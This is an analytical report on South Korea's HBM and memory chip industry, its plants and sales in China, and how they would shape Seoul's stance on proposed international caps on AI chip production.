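# South Korea's chip plants and chip sales in China, and how they would shape its response to a cap on AI chip output

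## What a cap on AI chip output would limit, and what South Korea makes

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to do the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and pays other companies to make them. Today's leading AI chips all need a fast kind of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make most of it.

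Some researchers who want to slow down the most advanced AI propose limiting how many AI chips the world makes. Such a limit would be hard to run without South Korea, which has a lot at stake in China. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants there that depend on American licences, and Korean chipmakers find many of their buyers there. Whether those ties would hinder South Korea's cooperation depends a good deal on whether the limit counts finished AI chips, memory, silicon wafers or factories.

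### How an AI chip is put together

An AI chip is several chips in a single package. The logic chip in the middle does the calculating. It is called leading-edge logic because its maker uses one of the most advanced production processes available. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data. In a further manufacturing step called advanced packaging, a plant joins the logic chip and the memory stacks by mounting them on a shared base with very fine wiring. The most important version for AI chips is CoWoS, a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

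HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Ordinary DRAM goes into servers, PCs and phones as separate chips or flat modules. For HBM, the manufacturer stacks DRAM chips, often twelve high, and runs vertical wires through the stack. A chip at the bottom, called the base die, connects the stack to the processor.

AI processors need HBM because ordinary memory modules are far too slow to keep them supplied with data, and money spent on a processor is wasted while it waits. *Total Recall*, a research note by Naji for the investment bank William Blair, puts one stack of HBM3E (the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips) at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes a second for a module of DDR5, the current ordinary DRAM. The HBM3E stack is therefore at least twelve times as fast. HBM4, the newest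 generation, exceeds 2 terabytes a second.

The Korean firms also make NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power and is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives. Samsung leads that market by revenue, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). Data centres buy a lot of NAND, but it is not part of the AI chip's package, so a limit on AI chips or their components would not cover it.

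### Who makes which part

Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung's share has risen quickly as SK Hynix's has fallen, but the two South Korean companies' combined share has changed little, from 79% to 83%.

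Samsung may already be ahead of SK Hynix in HBM revenue. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), a report for the Korean news site inews24, cites the brokerage Bernstein's estimates of third-quarter HBM revenue, which are $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based these estimates on regional export statistics, not company accounts. Because the companies' positions are shifting, any quota based on past sales would cause a dispute over the base year. A single quota for the whole country would avoid some of that dispute, at least between governments, and leave Seoul to divide the quota.

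Slightly more companies compete in ordinary DRAM. Samsung had 37.8% of all DRAM revenue (HBM included) in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 9% in the same quarter by Counterpoint's count, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

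HBM is a fairly small share of the Korean firms' DRAM revenue. Dividing Bernstein's HBM estimates by TrendForce's DRAM totals ($72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK Hynix) gives about 12% for Samsung and 14% for SK Hynix. These figures are rough because the two sources count differently. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell over the year even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because sales of ordinary DRAM grew much faster.

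Logic chips, by contrast, come mostly from Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which uses the same TrendForce data. These shares cover all contract work, including old and cheap processes, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic in AI chips at around 90%.

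Samsung's small share still matters, partly because of memory. The base die under an HBM4 stack is an advanced logic chip, and Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Orders for base dies helped Samsung's contract business grow in the second quarter, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. A rule about advanced logic would therefore also cover some of Samsung's memory production.

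Two further bottlenecks lie outside South Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that no other company offers advanced packaging at a scale or yield comparable to TSMC's, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

### Why HBM uses so much silicon

Chip plants process wafers, thin silicon discs that they later cut into chips. The usual measure of a plant's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a given period. A wafer of HBM holds far less usable memory than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, told an investor conference in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto 2026, *Micron*). This figure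 comes from one manufacturer, but Samsung and SK Hynix stack DRAM in broadly the same way and face the same physical constraints.

Part of the difference is the space taken up by the vertical wires that pass through every chip in the stack and by the extra circuits that move data in and out at high speed. That space would otherwise store data. The rest comes from wasted chips, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack, including all the good chips in it. If each of twelve layers goes on correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks work. At 98%, about 78% do.

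Samsung's HBM4 yield, the share of its output that works, rose from under 60% in February 2026 to 80% by August, according to Korean press reports collected in TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). On those figures, Samsung could get at least a third more working stacks from the same number of wafers without expanding its plants.

HBM and ordinary DRAM begin on much the same production lines, so a manufacturer can shift capacity from one to the other. By the same ratio, each wafer moved from HBM to ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits. SK Hynix made such a shift in 2026. Its HBM4 ran into trouble in customer testing, and TrendForce's analysts said in June that the company had moved some HBM4 capacity to server and low-power DRAM, as 권 recounts.

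### What an output cap is, and the forms it could take

An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much of a key component, manufacturers may make in a period, whoever the buyers are. An export control is a state's rule on what its companies may sell to whom. People often confuse the two because both restrict chips and involve inspectors and licences. Samsung can make as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it likes under an export control, provided the buyers are acceptable, but a cap on HBM would require it to stop at the limit even if every buyer were in the United States.

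Some of the best-known proposals for international chip agreements are export controls in this sense. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would build on existing controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools and add conditions for safe use. The agreement aims to keep chips out of the wrong hands, but total production could keep rising.

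A cap proper could take several forms:

- a halt to all production of new AI chips
- a ceiling on the number of finished AI chips made each year
- a ceiling on HBM
- a ceiling on wafer starts, either for DRAM or for leading-edge logic
- a freeze on new plants, or on the tools that go into them

These limits would have very different effects on South Korea. If the cap were on finished AI chips, the natural place to count them would be where the parts are assembled, which for most AI chips is TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan. The Korean firms would get fewer orders for HBM, and they could use the spare wafers for ordinary DRAM. In principle, the agreement might even work for a while without South Korea signing it. That would be precarious, because Samsung makes HBM and also runs an advanced logic business, so a South Korea outside the agreement would have a head start on building its own AI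 chips, although it would lack packaging on TSMC's scale.

A cap on the number of AI chips would let total computing power keep growing, because each generation of chips is faster than the last. A serious agreement would probably have to set its cap in some standard measure of performance. A cap on the number of HBM stacks would have the same problem, since an HBM4 stack moves data more than 50% faster than an HBM3E stack.

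A cap on HBM output would need South Korea's cooperation, because Korean companies hold 83% of the market and no other country could enforce one. Micron could not replace the Korean companies' output if they stopped production, or keep total output under the cap if they carried on. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. A cap at the 2026 level would therefore limit output immediately, leaving 2027 production at least a third below that forecast.

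Wafer starts are easier to count than stacks, but a ceiling on DRAM wafers would cover memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers as well as HBM, and manufacturers would choose what to cut. A firm allowed to start 100 wafers a week, with 20 of them for HBM, could double its HBM wafers to 40 and stay within the limit by cutting other memory from 80 wafers to 60. A DRAM ceiling would therefore restrain AI chips only if a separate rule limited HBM, and even then better yields would allow more chips per wafer. A ceiling on leading-edge logic wafers would mainly affect TSMC. In South Korea, it would affect Samsung's contract chipmaking business, including its production of base dies.

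A freeze on new plants would be the slowest of the five to take effect. 凤凰网 reports that Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory plants to start production only in 2028, so a freeze agreed now would have little effect on output in 2027. Existing plants could still switch to finer processes. A freeze on tools would take effect sooner, because those upgrades also require new machines.

A full halt, the bluntest form of cap, would more or less close the Korean HBM business for as long as it lasted, because HBM has few large customers apart from the makers of AI chips. The rest of the memory business could carry on, provided inspectors could confirm that nobody was stacking the chips into HBM.

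### What the published proposals say about production

The most detailed text is a complete draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Its main rule bans training AI models with more than a certain amount of computation, and it covers chip production so that compliance with the ban can be checked.

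Under Article VI of the draft treaty, which covers production, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication until a declared data centre installs it. The stages the draft lists for monitoring are the making of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that cannot be tracked would have to stop making AI chips until it can be. The article's last paragraph lets the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limits should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". They are meant to prevent a stockpile of chips or spare capacity that would let a country leave the treaty and build dangerous AI quickly.

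The draft makes the cap optional and gives no number for it. In their notes, the MIRI researchers consider banning all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring fails. They prefer to let production continue because the chips are useful and, they think, trackable. They also expect little effect on other products, and the draft does not restrict sales of non-AI chips between member countries. These terms look fairly mild for Korean memory makers.

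Other clauses in the draft are stricter. Any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council. Whether that covers the machines in an HBM line would depend on an annex that has not yet been written. If it does, Washington and Beijing could each veto new tools for Samsung and SK Hynix, which would be close to a freeze on tools, though the draft does not call it one. Article VIII also restricts research into better ways to make AI chips and their components, which on a natural reading includes the next generation of HBM. If South Korea stayed out, it would have more trouble buying chipmaking equipment, since the draft presumes against selling it to non-members and South Korea can buy EUV machines only from ASML.

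A stricter version comes from the same institute. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. They reason that most of the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They cite forecasts that the stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so stopping production early would prevent most of that growth. They think a pause is feasible because chip plants are expensive, large and fragile. They also think rival states could easily verify it, since they would only need to check that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips. As a last resort, they say, a state might impose a pause unilaterally.

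Barnett and colleagues grade how ready each tool is. They give the top grade to verifying that a plant has shut down and to spotting the construction of a new one. Inspecting a working plant to check that it stays under a maximum number of chips gets only a medium, meaning it would still take significant effort. A shutdown is easy to detect from outside, by satellite or from the electricity meter, but a Korean memory plant that stopped making HBM and carried on with ordinary DRAM would look much the same as before. Any cap that spares ordinary DRAM would therefore need the harder kind of inspection, inside plants that hold some of the most closely guarded trade secrets in Korean industry.

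The third proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is less detailed. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop the training of AI models above a threshold. It lists production caps and quotas as a regulatory tool, alongside export controls. The rules would set in advance how many chips companies may make or sell, licences and fines would enforce them, and supply-chain audits would catch cheating. Most of the paper's mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so the ideas about caps trace back to a fairly small group of people.

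Few proposals for international AI agreements would cap chip production. In a 2026 comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory found production caps in two, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and the Pause Button paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Six included tracking of chip production. The count of caps is slightly low because the comparison left out the moratorium proposed by Barnett and colleagues. Most people who have thought about controlling AI through hardware want to know where the chips are but have not called for making fewer of them.

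All eight proposals come from researchers and campaigners, not governments. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. The recent government action they cite as most relevant to chips is American export controls, which restrict who can buy chips but don't limit total output. Seoul's response to an output cap therefore has to be inferred from how it has handled export controls and trade.

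Koopmanschap and Barten judge that halting production of new chips is technically feasible today, because so few plants and suppliers would have to stop. They assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may prevent a halt before technical ones do. Their analysis does not cover company revenue, the American licences or Beijing's likely reaction, all of which a South Korean government would weigh when considering a draft cap.

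## Four views of what the China exposure would make Seoul do

South Korea's exposure to China has three parts: the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there, the chips that Korean firms sell to China and Hong Kong, and the Chinese materials that Korean chipmaking needs. People who study this exposure disagree about which way it pushes Seoul. Most write about export controls rather than output caps, and ask whether Seoul should help Washington keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China. The views on a cap attributed to them here are mostly inferences from that work, and some of them might reject those inferences.

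Their arguments lead to four forecasts. Seoul might stall for fear of offending Beijing. It might do whatever Washington wants. It might decide based on whether China signs. Or China might matter less than it seems, because a country whose economy depends on chips would dislike any limit on making them.

### Seoul would refuse, delay or ask for exemptions

Korean chipmakers need Chinese customers, and they also need equipment and design software from the United States and its allies. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East Asian economies, calls this a "dual dependence" in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026). China is the largest buyer of Korean chips and also hosts Korean plants, so a quarrel with Beijing could hurt both their sales and their plants there. Seong-ho Sheen, a professor at Seoul National University, said in 2023 that Samsung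 and SK Hynix "simply cannot ignore business prospects in China" (Solís and Sheen, *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls*).

Koreans call the policy that grew out of this *anmigyeongjung*, roughly "security with America, economy with China". The policy has become harder to maintain. Wakabayashi (2025) reported in *South Korea caught between US and China in trade war* that Beijing had warned Seoul not to side with Washington, while a preliminary tariff deal with President Trump called for large Korean investments in the United States.

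Tran (2026), of the London School of Economics, gives the fullest explanation of why a government in this position would stall rather than pick a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats South Korea as a "technological swing state", a middle power with enough technology and diplomatic room that both great powers have reason to court it. Siding firmly with one of them is hard to undo. Firms rebuild their supply chains, regulators adopt one bloc's standards, and the other power may retaliate. While nobody knows how the rivalry will turn out, a government can reasonably give something up to keep the choice open. Tran calls the resulting policy "delay and hedging".

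Tran's main evidence is how Seoul handled the American export controls of 2022 and 2023. Seoul asked for waivers for the Korean plants in China and got them, which gave Samsung and SK Hynix time to rearrange their investments. Tran concedes that the position is fragile because it depends on the goodwill of whoever governs in Washington. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the main waiver with a licence that the firms must renew each year.

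The rest of the case is fear of punishment by Beijing. In *South Korea’s Companies Face Increasing Competition from Within China*, Walters writes that Beijing is building a legal toolkit for use against foreign firms, and considers Korean companies with factories in China particularly vulnerable to it. Walters also thinks Seoul has avoided confronting Beijing and left the firms to manage the risk. Nobody has promised to share the damage if Beijing retaliates. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and United States* notes that Chip 4, a semiconductor grouping of the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, offers nothing like the guarantee in a military alliance, where an attack on one member counts as an attack on all.

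Some authors conclude from this that Washington should pay for cooperation. Park's *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies. A student policy group (Li, Anderson and colleagues) makes a similar case in *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*. They expect allies who bear too much of the cost to drift into "political resistance or gradual noncompliance", and prefer investment and predictable rules to pressure.

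All this suggests that Seoul would be more likely to bargain over a cap than to refuse it outright. It might ask to exclude the plants in China from the count, to phase the limit in over several years, or to be paid. The first request has some precedent. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could press South Korea to restrict its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but the draft exempts some equipment for existing foreign-owned plants, according to *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (Nam, 2026).

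Delay would give Seoul more leverage against a cap than it did against export controls. Because Korean plants use American equipment, Washington could impose the controls without Korean consent, and Seoul could only ask for relief. A cap on HBM would have little effect until Korea applied it. While Seoul delayed, firms that expected a limit could build up stock. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American controls. Any cap with a long notice period would encourage the same stockpiling on a larger scale.

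Even so, none of the writers closest to this view says that Seoul would refuse a cap. AMRO wants Korea to take part in supply-chain and export-control talks so that no government can disrupt production by acting alone, and a negotiated cap might appeal to AMRO for the same reason. Park and the students think that compensation would work. Tran's argument about keeping options open is also somewhat weaker if the cap has an expiry date or an exit clause, since signing would then be easier to reverse, although Korea could not easily win back customers it had lost to a rival outside the cap.

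### Seoul would follow Washington

The opposite forecast rests on the Korean plants' need for American permission to install new equipment in China. Memory makers need that equipment to move to finer processes and stay competitive. AMRO reports that the controls already limit upgrades there and that uncertainty over renewals discourages long-term investment. After the plants lost their waiver in 2025, The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China* (2025) judged that the loss threatened their long-term viability. Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* describes the firms' fears of angering President Trump and of their plants falling behind technically. If the plants decline without American approval, Seoul can't save them by defying the United States.

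The second premise is that Korea will lose much of the Chinese market whatever it does. The main advocate is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* compares memory with solar panels and telecommunications equipment, where foreign suppliers lost their place in China once local firms matured. ITIF expects the same to happen as China's memory makers improve, and calls Korea's current export volumes to China "increasingly unsustainable". If ITIF is right, Seoul would lose less by siding with Washington than one would expect from today's trade figures. ITIF wants Korea to align its export controls with American ones and ask for protection from blanket tariffs in return.

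Trade data offer some support for this. The Bank of Korea, as reported in Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026), finds that the AI boom has made the chip industry less dependent on China and more dependent on Taiwan, where most AI chips are assembled. Sheen adds that Seoul has a more self-interested reason to go along with Washington, because American efforts to hold back Chinese chipmakers also hold back Korea's future competitors.

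In *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*, Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington goes further and argues that Chinese and American pressure on Korea are "different in kind". Girishankar argues that Chinese pressure is meant to create lasting technological dependence, while American pressure reflects domestic politics and an effort to rebalance trade. Treating them alike, in this view, "mistakenly encourages hedging". Girishankar also thinks Korean business has already chosen the United States, because its investment there has risen steeply while its investment in China has declined. Polling by the Asan Institute in Seoul shows overwhelming support for siding with the United States over China. Sheen, writing three years earlier, reported that most South Koreans wanted friendly relations with China. These findings are compatible, since people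 may not want to choose but still prefer one side if forced to.

This argument has several weaknesses as a forecast. ITIF and Girishankar are mostly saying what Seoul *should* do, and a government may not take the advice. A market that will shrink over ten years still brings in money in the meantime, and Korean presidents serve a single five-year term. The firms don't act as if they have given up on China. Walters notes that SK Hynix's sales there have grown since 2020, and 观察者网's *韩国芯片“爆单”背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *East Asia Forum*, reports that both firms put new money into their Chinese plants in 2025. ITIF also concedes that Beijing has leverage over Korea's supply of materials. China's export licences require sellers to disclose their customers, so Beijing can trace where a material ends up and refuse supplies to firms that sell to its rivals.

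In a milder version, Seoul sides with Washington and expects something in return. Lee (2024), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explores a role for South Korea as a "critical technology wingman" of the United States, with benefits to both. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, describe alignment as a way to gain leverage. By making parts that American AI companies can't easily replace, Korea can bargain for security commitments and access to technology. They also warn that if Washington pulls back from the region or keeps treating the alliance as a series of deals, Korea could end up without a reliable partner, or trapped inside American systems. A government that thinks this way might agree to an American request for a cap, but it would expect concessions such as security commitments or access to technology.

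The larger problem is that Seoul would follow Washington in supporting a cap only if Washington wanted one. If an American administration opposed a cap, Seoul would oppose it too, and the plants' dependence on American licences would strengthen that opposition.

In November 2026, Washington came the closest it has come to objecting to how much Korea makes, when the Office of the United States Trade Representative accused South Korea of using state support to build too much capacity in chips and other industries. Its main example was a planned complex in the southwest, where Samsung and SK Hynix have pledged to build four plants between them. It proposed tariffs of 15% on Korean goods and warned that they could rise to 25%. Faisal (2026), in *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*, reported President Lee Jae Myung's reply that the world had too few chips. A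 day later, Nam (2026), in *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure*, reported that the two firms were still preparing nonbinding agreements for the site.

When Washington complained about volume, Seoul's first response was to argue. This is weak evidence against the view that Seoul would simply obey, because it is only the start of a negotiation and Washington was hardly asking for fewer chips worldwide. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is also threatening the two firms with higher tariffs unless they expand production in the United States. The same article says that Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, dropped a plan for two large plants in New York after struggling to get American approval for equipment going to its plant in Dalian, in north-east China. Although Washington can block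 equipment for the Chinese plants, the Koreans have investments they can withhold in response. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) stresses this Korean leverage in its title.

### Beijing's decision would settle it

Both of these forecasts assume that Washington and Beijing want opposite things. They do on export controls, which target China, but they could agree on a cap. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead the agreement together. They think such a coalition could attract "nearly all other states, even if some are reluctant", largely through the two countries' influence. Members would also get benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could use economic sanctions where those were not enough.

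The implications for Korea are an inference from the draft, but a fairly direct one. With export controls, Seoul offends Beijing if it agrees and Washington if it refuses. If both powers had signed a cap, only refusing would offend them. Korea's plants in China would still be exposed, but that would now be a reason to consent. If Seoul refused, Washington could withhold equipment, Beijing could disrupt the plants' operations, and Seoul would have no great power to turn to for protection.

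The draft's terms add to the pressure. Each member must apply the rules within its own jurisdiction, so China would have to enforce them at any Korean-owned plant there, even if Seoul had not signed. The draft also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to non-members, including equipment for non-AI chips. If South Korea stayed out to protect its HBM business, it could therefore put its ordinary memory business at risk too. It also could not sign and keep producing in secret if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that plants capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide.

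A cap without China would affect Seoul differently. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the export-control scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, members would withhold the most advanced AI chips from countries that stayed out. If China stayed out, Seoul would face its old dilemma again.

It is hard to predict how Beijing would react to a cap it had not signed, and its reaction might depend on which chips the cap covered. American rules already restrict sales of HBM to China, so a limit on Korean HBM would fall mainly on American AI companies. Beijing might welcome that and have no reason to punish Seoul. It might object to a limit on ordinary DRAM, because Chinese makers of phones, PCs and servers buy a great deal of it. This is speculation, but it suggests that whether China signs is too crude a test, since a cap that China merely tolerates could be nearly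 as easy for Seoul as one that China joins.

Scher and colleagues themselves raise one of the better objections, which is that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. South Korea arguably belongs in that group. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would make it more dangerous for Seoul to refuse the cap, but it wouldn't make the cap more attractive.

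A deal between the US and China might even weaken Korea's bargaining position. In Tran's account, Korea has bargaining power because each great power fears driving it towards the other. Once the two have struck a deal, they have less need to compete for Korea's support. Korea would also start without a seat on the draft's Executive Council, so it might have to cut production under limits it had no vote on. But Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", and a country that makes most of the world's HBM surely has that. Tran also thinks that great powers that can't verify each other's promises can use trusted middle powers as certifiers. Korea could ask for a council seat, or a role in inspections, in return for signing.

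### Korea would resist a cap even without the China exposure

Another view is that Seoul's main motive may be Korea's dependence on chip income from any buyer, not its exposure to China. Even if Samsung and SK Hynix sold their Chinese plants and found other buyers for everything they sell in China, it is hard to believe that Seoul would welcome a limit on AI chips. No one advocates this view outright, so it is best taken as an objection to the other three.

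South Korea depends so heavily on chips that its government would be wary of a production limit even without a threat from China. AMRO describes the chip industry as "macro-critical for growth, employment, and fiscal revenues", and that would be true wherever the chips were sold. 观察者网 reports that semiconductors made up more than two-fifths of Korean exports in June 2026.

The most important buyers of HBM are also not Chinese. The Korea Times (2026) reported a partnership between SK Hynix and Nvidia, valued at more than $500 billion, that covers HBM for future AI systems and cooperation on large data centres. A cap on AI chips or HBM would reduce this kind of business long before it affected sales of ordinary memory to Chinese phone makers.

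South Korea also wants AI chips for itself. KEI's *What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation* describes President Lee's "megaprojects" plan, announced in June 2026, which includes 550 trillion won of investment in data centres by 2029. Those data centres will need large numbers of American AI processors. Draudt-Véjares and Lee recount that the government says it aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Nvidia has promised the country 260,000 processors by 2030. Under a cap, Korea would therefore lose as a buyer as well as a seller. Its loss as a buyer has nothing to do with China, and papers on dual dependence leave it out because export controls on China don't cause it.

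The dispute over the new plants in the southwest fits this view reasonably well, because it was about quantity and President Lee defended the quantity.

Dependence on chip income gives Seoul a reason to refuse a cap only if the cap would reduce that income. Producers who agree to make less of something scarce can sometimes earn more from it. AMRO describes past slumps in which memory prices fell by 40 to 60 percent, and an agreed limit might spare Korea part of the next one. The influence of chip income on Seoul's decision is also hard to separate from the influence of China, because much of that income comes from Chinese buyers.

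The two explanations lead to different predictions about which caps Seoul would fight hardest. If fear of Beijing drives policy, Seoul should worry most about limits on ordinary memory, or on anything the plants in China make, and less about a limit on HBM that goes to American customers. If income drives policy, Seoul should resist the HBM limit most, and it might tolerate a rule that closed one of the plants in China if the firms could make up the lost sales in Korea.

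### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions.

- Would a cap reach the plants in China at all? If they make nothing that the cap counts, Seoul has no factories to protect from it, and one of the main reasons for stalling disappears.
- Who has more power over the plants, Washington or Beijing? ITIF's argument needs American control of equipment to outweigh whatever China can do as host and supplier. Those who expect Seoul to stall think Beijing's hold is at least strong enough to make open defiance too risky.
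- How much does the Chinese market weigh, both now and in a few years' time? ITIF expects Korean sales there to shrink. AMRO treats China as a large and lasting customer, though it also warns that Chinese chips may replace Korean ones.
- Would a cap cost Korea money? If higher prices made up for lower volume, the income objection would lose most of its force, and Seoul might have less need of compensation.
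- Would Chinese chipmakers be under the same limit? CXMT in DRAM and YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash, could take business from Samsung and SK Hynix if a cap held back only the Koreans. China's signature would be worth much less to Seoul if the agreement left those two firms free to grow.
- How does Seoul behave under pressure? Tran looks at the waivers and sees a government playing for time. Girishankar looks at where Korean companies put their money and sees a choice already made. They may both be right, since one is describing the government and the other the firms, but a cap would need the government's signature.

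## What the Korean plants in China make, and whether a cap would reach them

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory at three sites in China. Samsung's Xi'an site and SK Hynix's Dalian site make NAND flash, the storage memory that sits outside an AI chip's package. SK Hynix's Wuxi site makes DRAM. None of the three appears to make HBM, though for Wuxi this is an inference from where SK Hynix is building its HBM lines. If the inference is right, a cap on HBM or on finished AI chips would not cover anything these sites make. A cap on all DRAM would cover Wuxi's output, and a freeze on chipmaking tools could stop upgrades at all three sites.

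### The NAND plants at Xi'an and Dalian

Samsung opened its first Xi'an plant in 2014 and a second, called X2, in 2020. The first plant makes Samsung's eighth-generation NAND, V8, which has 236 layers of memory cells. Adding layers fits more data on each wafer and lowers the cost per bit, so NAND makers compete largely on layer count.

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Samsung was converting Xi'an to its ninth-generation NAND, V9, which has 286 layers. Unnamed insiders gave Reuters targets of 5,000 V9 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026). A month later Korean newspapers gave higher numbers, a rise from about 10,000 V9 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year, according to 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026). The two Xi'an plants would then have a combined capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month,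 roughly a third of Samsung's NAND capacity worldwide. Both accounts probably describe the same project. Samsung has confirmed the upgrade but not the numbers.

*삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung told Reuters it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new facility. That is hard to reconcile with the Korean press figures. 凤凰网 reports that 20% to 30% of X2's sixth-generation lines will switch to V9. If V9 makes up 50,000 of the final 100,000 wafers, the remaining old lines can make at most the other 50,000. The switch would then supply only about 20,000 of the 40,000 extra V9 wafers. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from new tools in X2's empty cleanroom, where Samsung plans an electroplating line. Either the press figures are wrong, or Samsung is increasing wafer output without constructing a new building.

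SK Hynix acquired its Dalian plant by buying Intel's NAND business, which also included patents and research staff. It paid $6.6 billion in December 2021 and $2.2 billion in March 2025, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for its US share listing. China's competition regulator attached conditions to the deal that still bind the company. SK Hynix runs the business through an American subsidiary, Solidigm, whose only NAND plant is the one in Dalian.

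Dalian makes 192-layer NAND, and SK Hynix wants to move it to 240 layers or more. Reuters' sources said the company had permission to make chips of up to 240 layers there and might ask Washington to let it develop chips of more than 300. SK Hynix has also been equipping a second plant at Dalian since the third quarter of 2026. 赵's *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地* gives its planned capacity as about 30,000 wafers a month. A second phase could raise the company's production in China by 50%, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to expand production capacity in China*. If those 30,000 wafers are the 50% increase, Dalian's present capacity is about 60,000 a month, but the two figures may not cover the same production.

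Both firms have been losing NAND sales in China to YMTC, and both want to sell more storage to AI data centres. 凤凰网 cites a TrendForce forecast that solid-state drives for businesses, the kind data centres use, will make up 57% of NAND demand in 2027, up from 45% in 2026. Samsung's V9 wafers are meant for those drives. So the Xi'an plant already depends on the AI boom, even though it makes no part of an AI chip.

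### The DRAM plant at Wuxi

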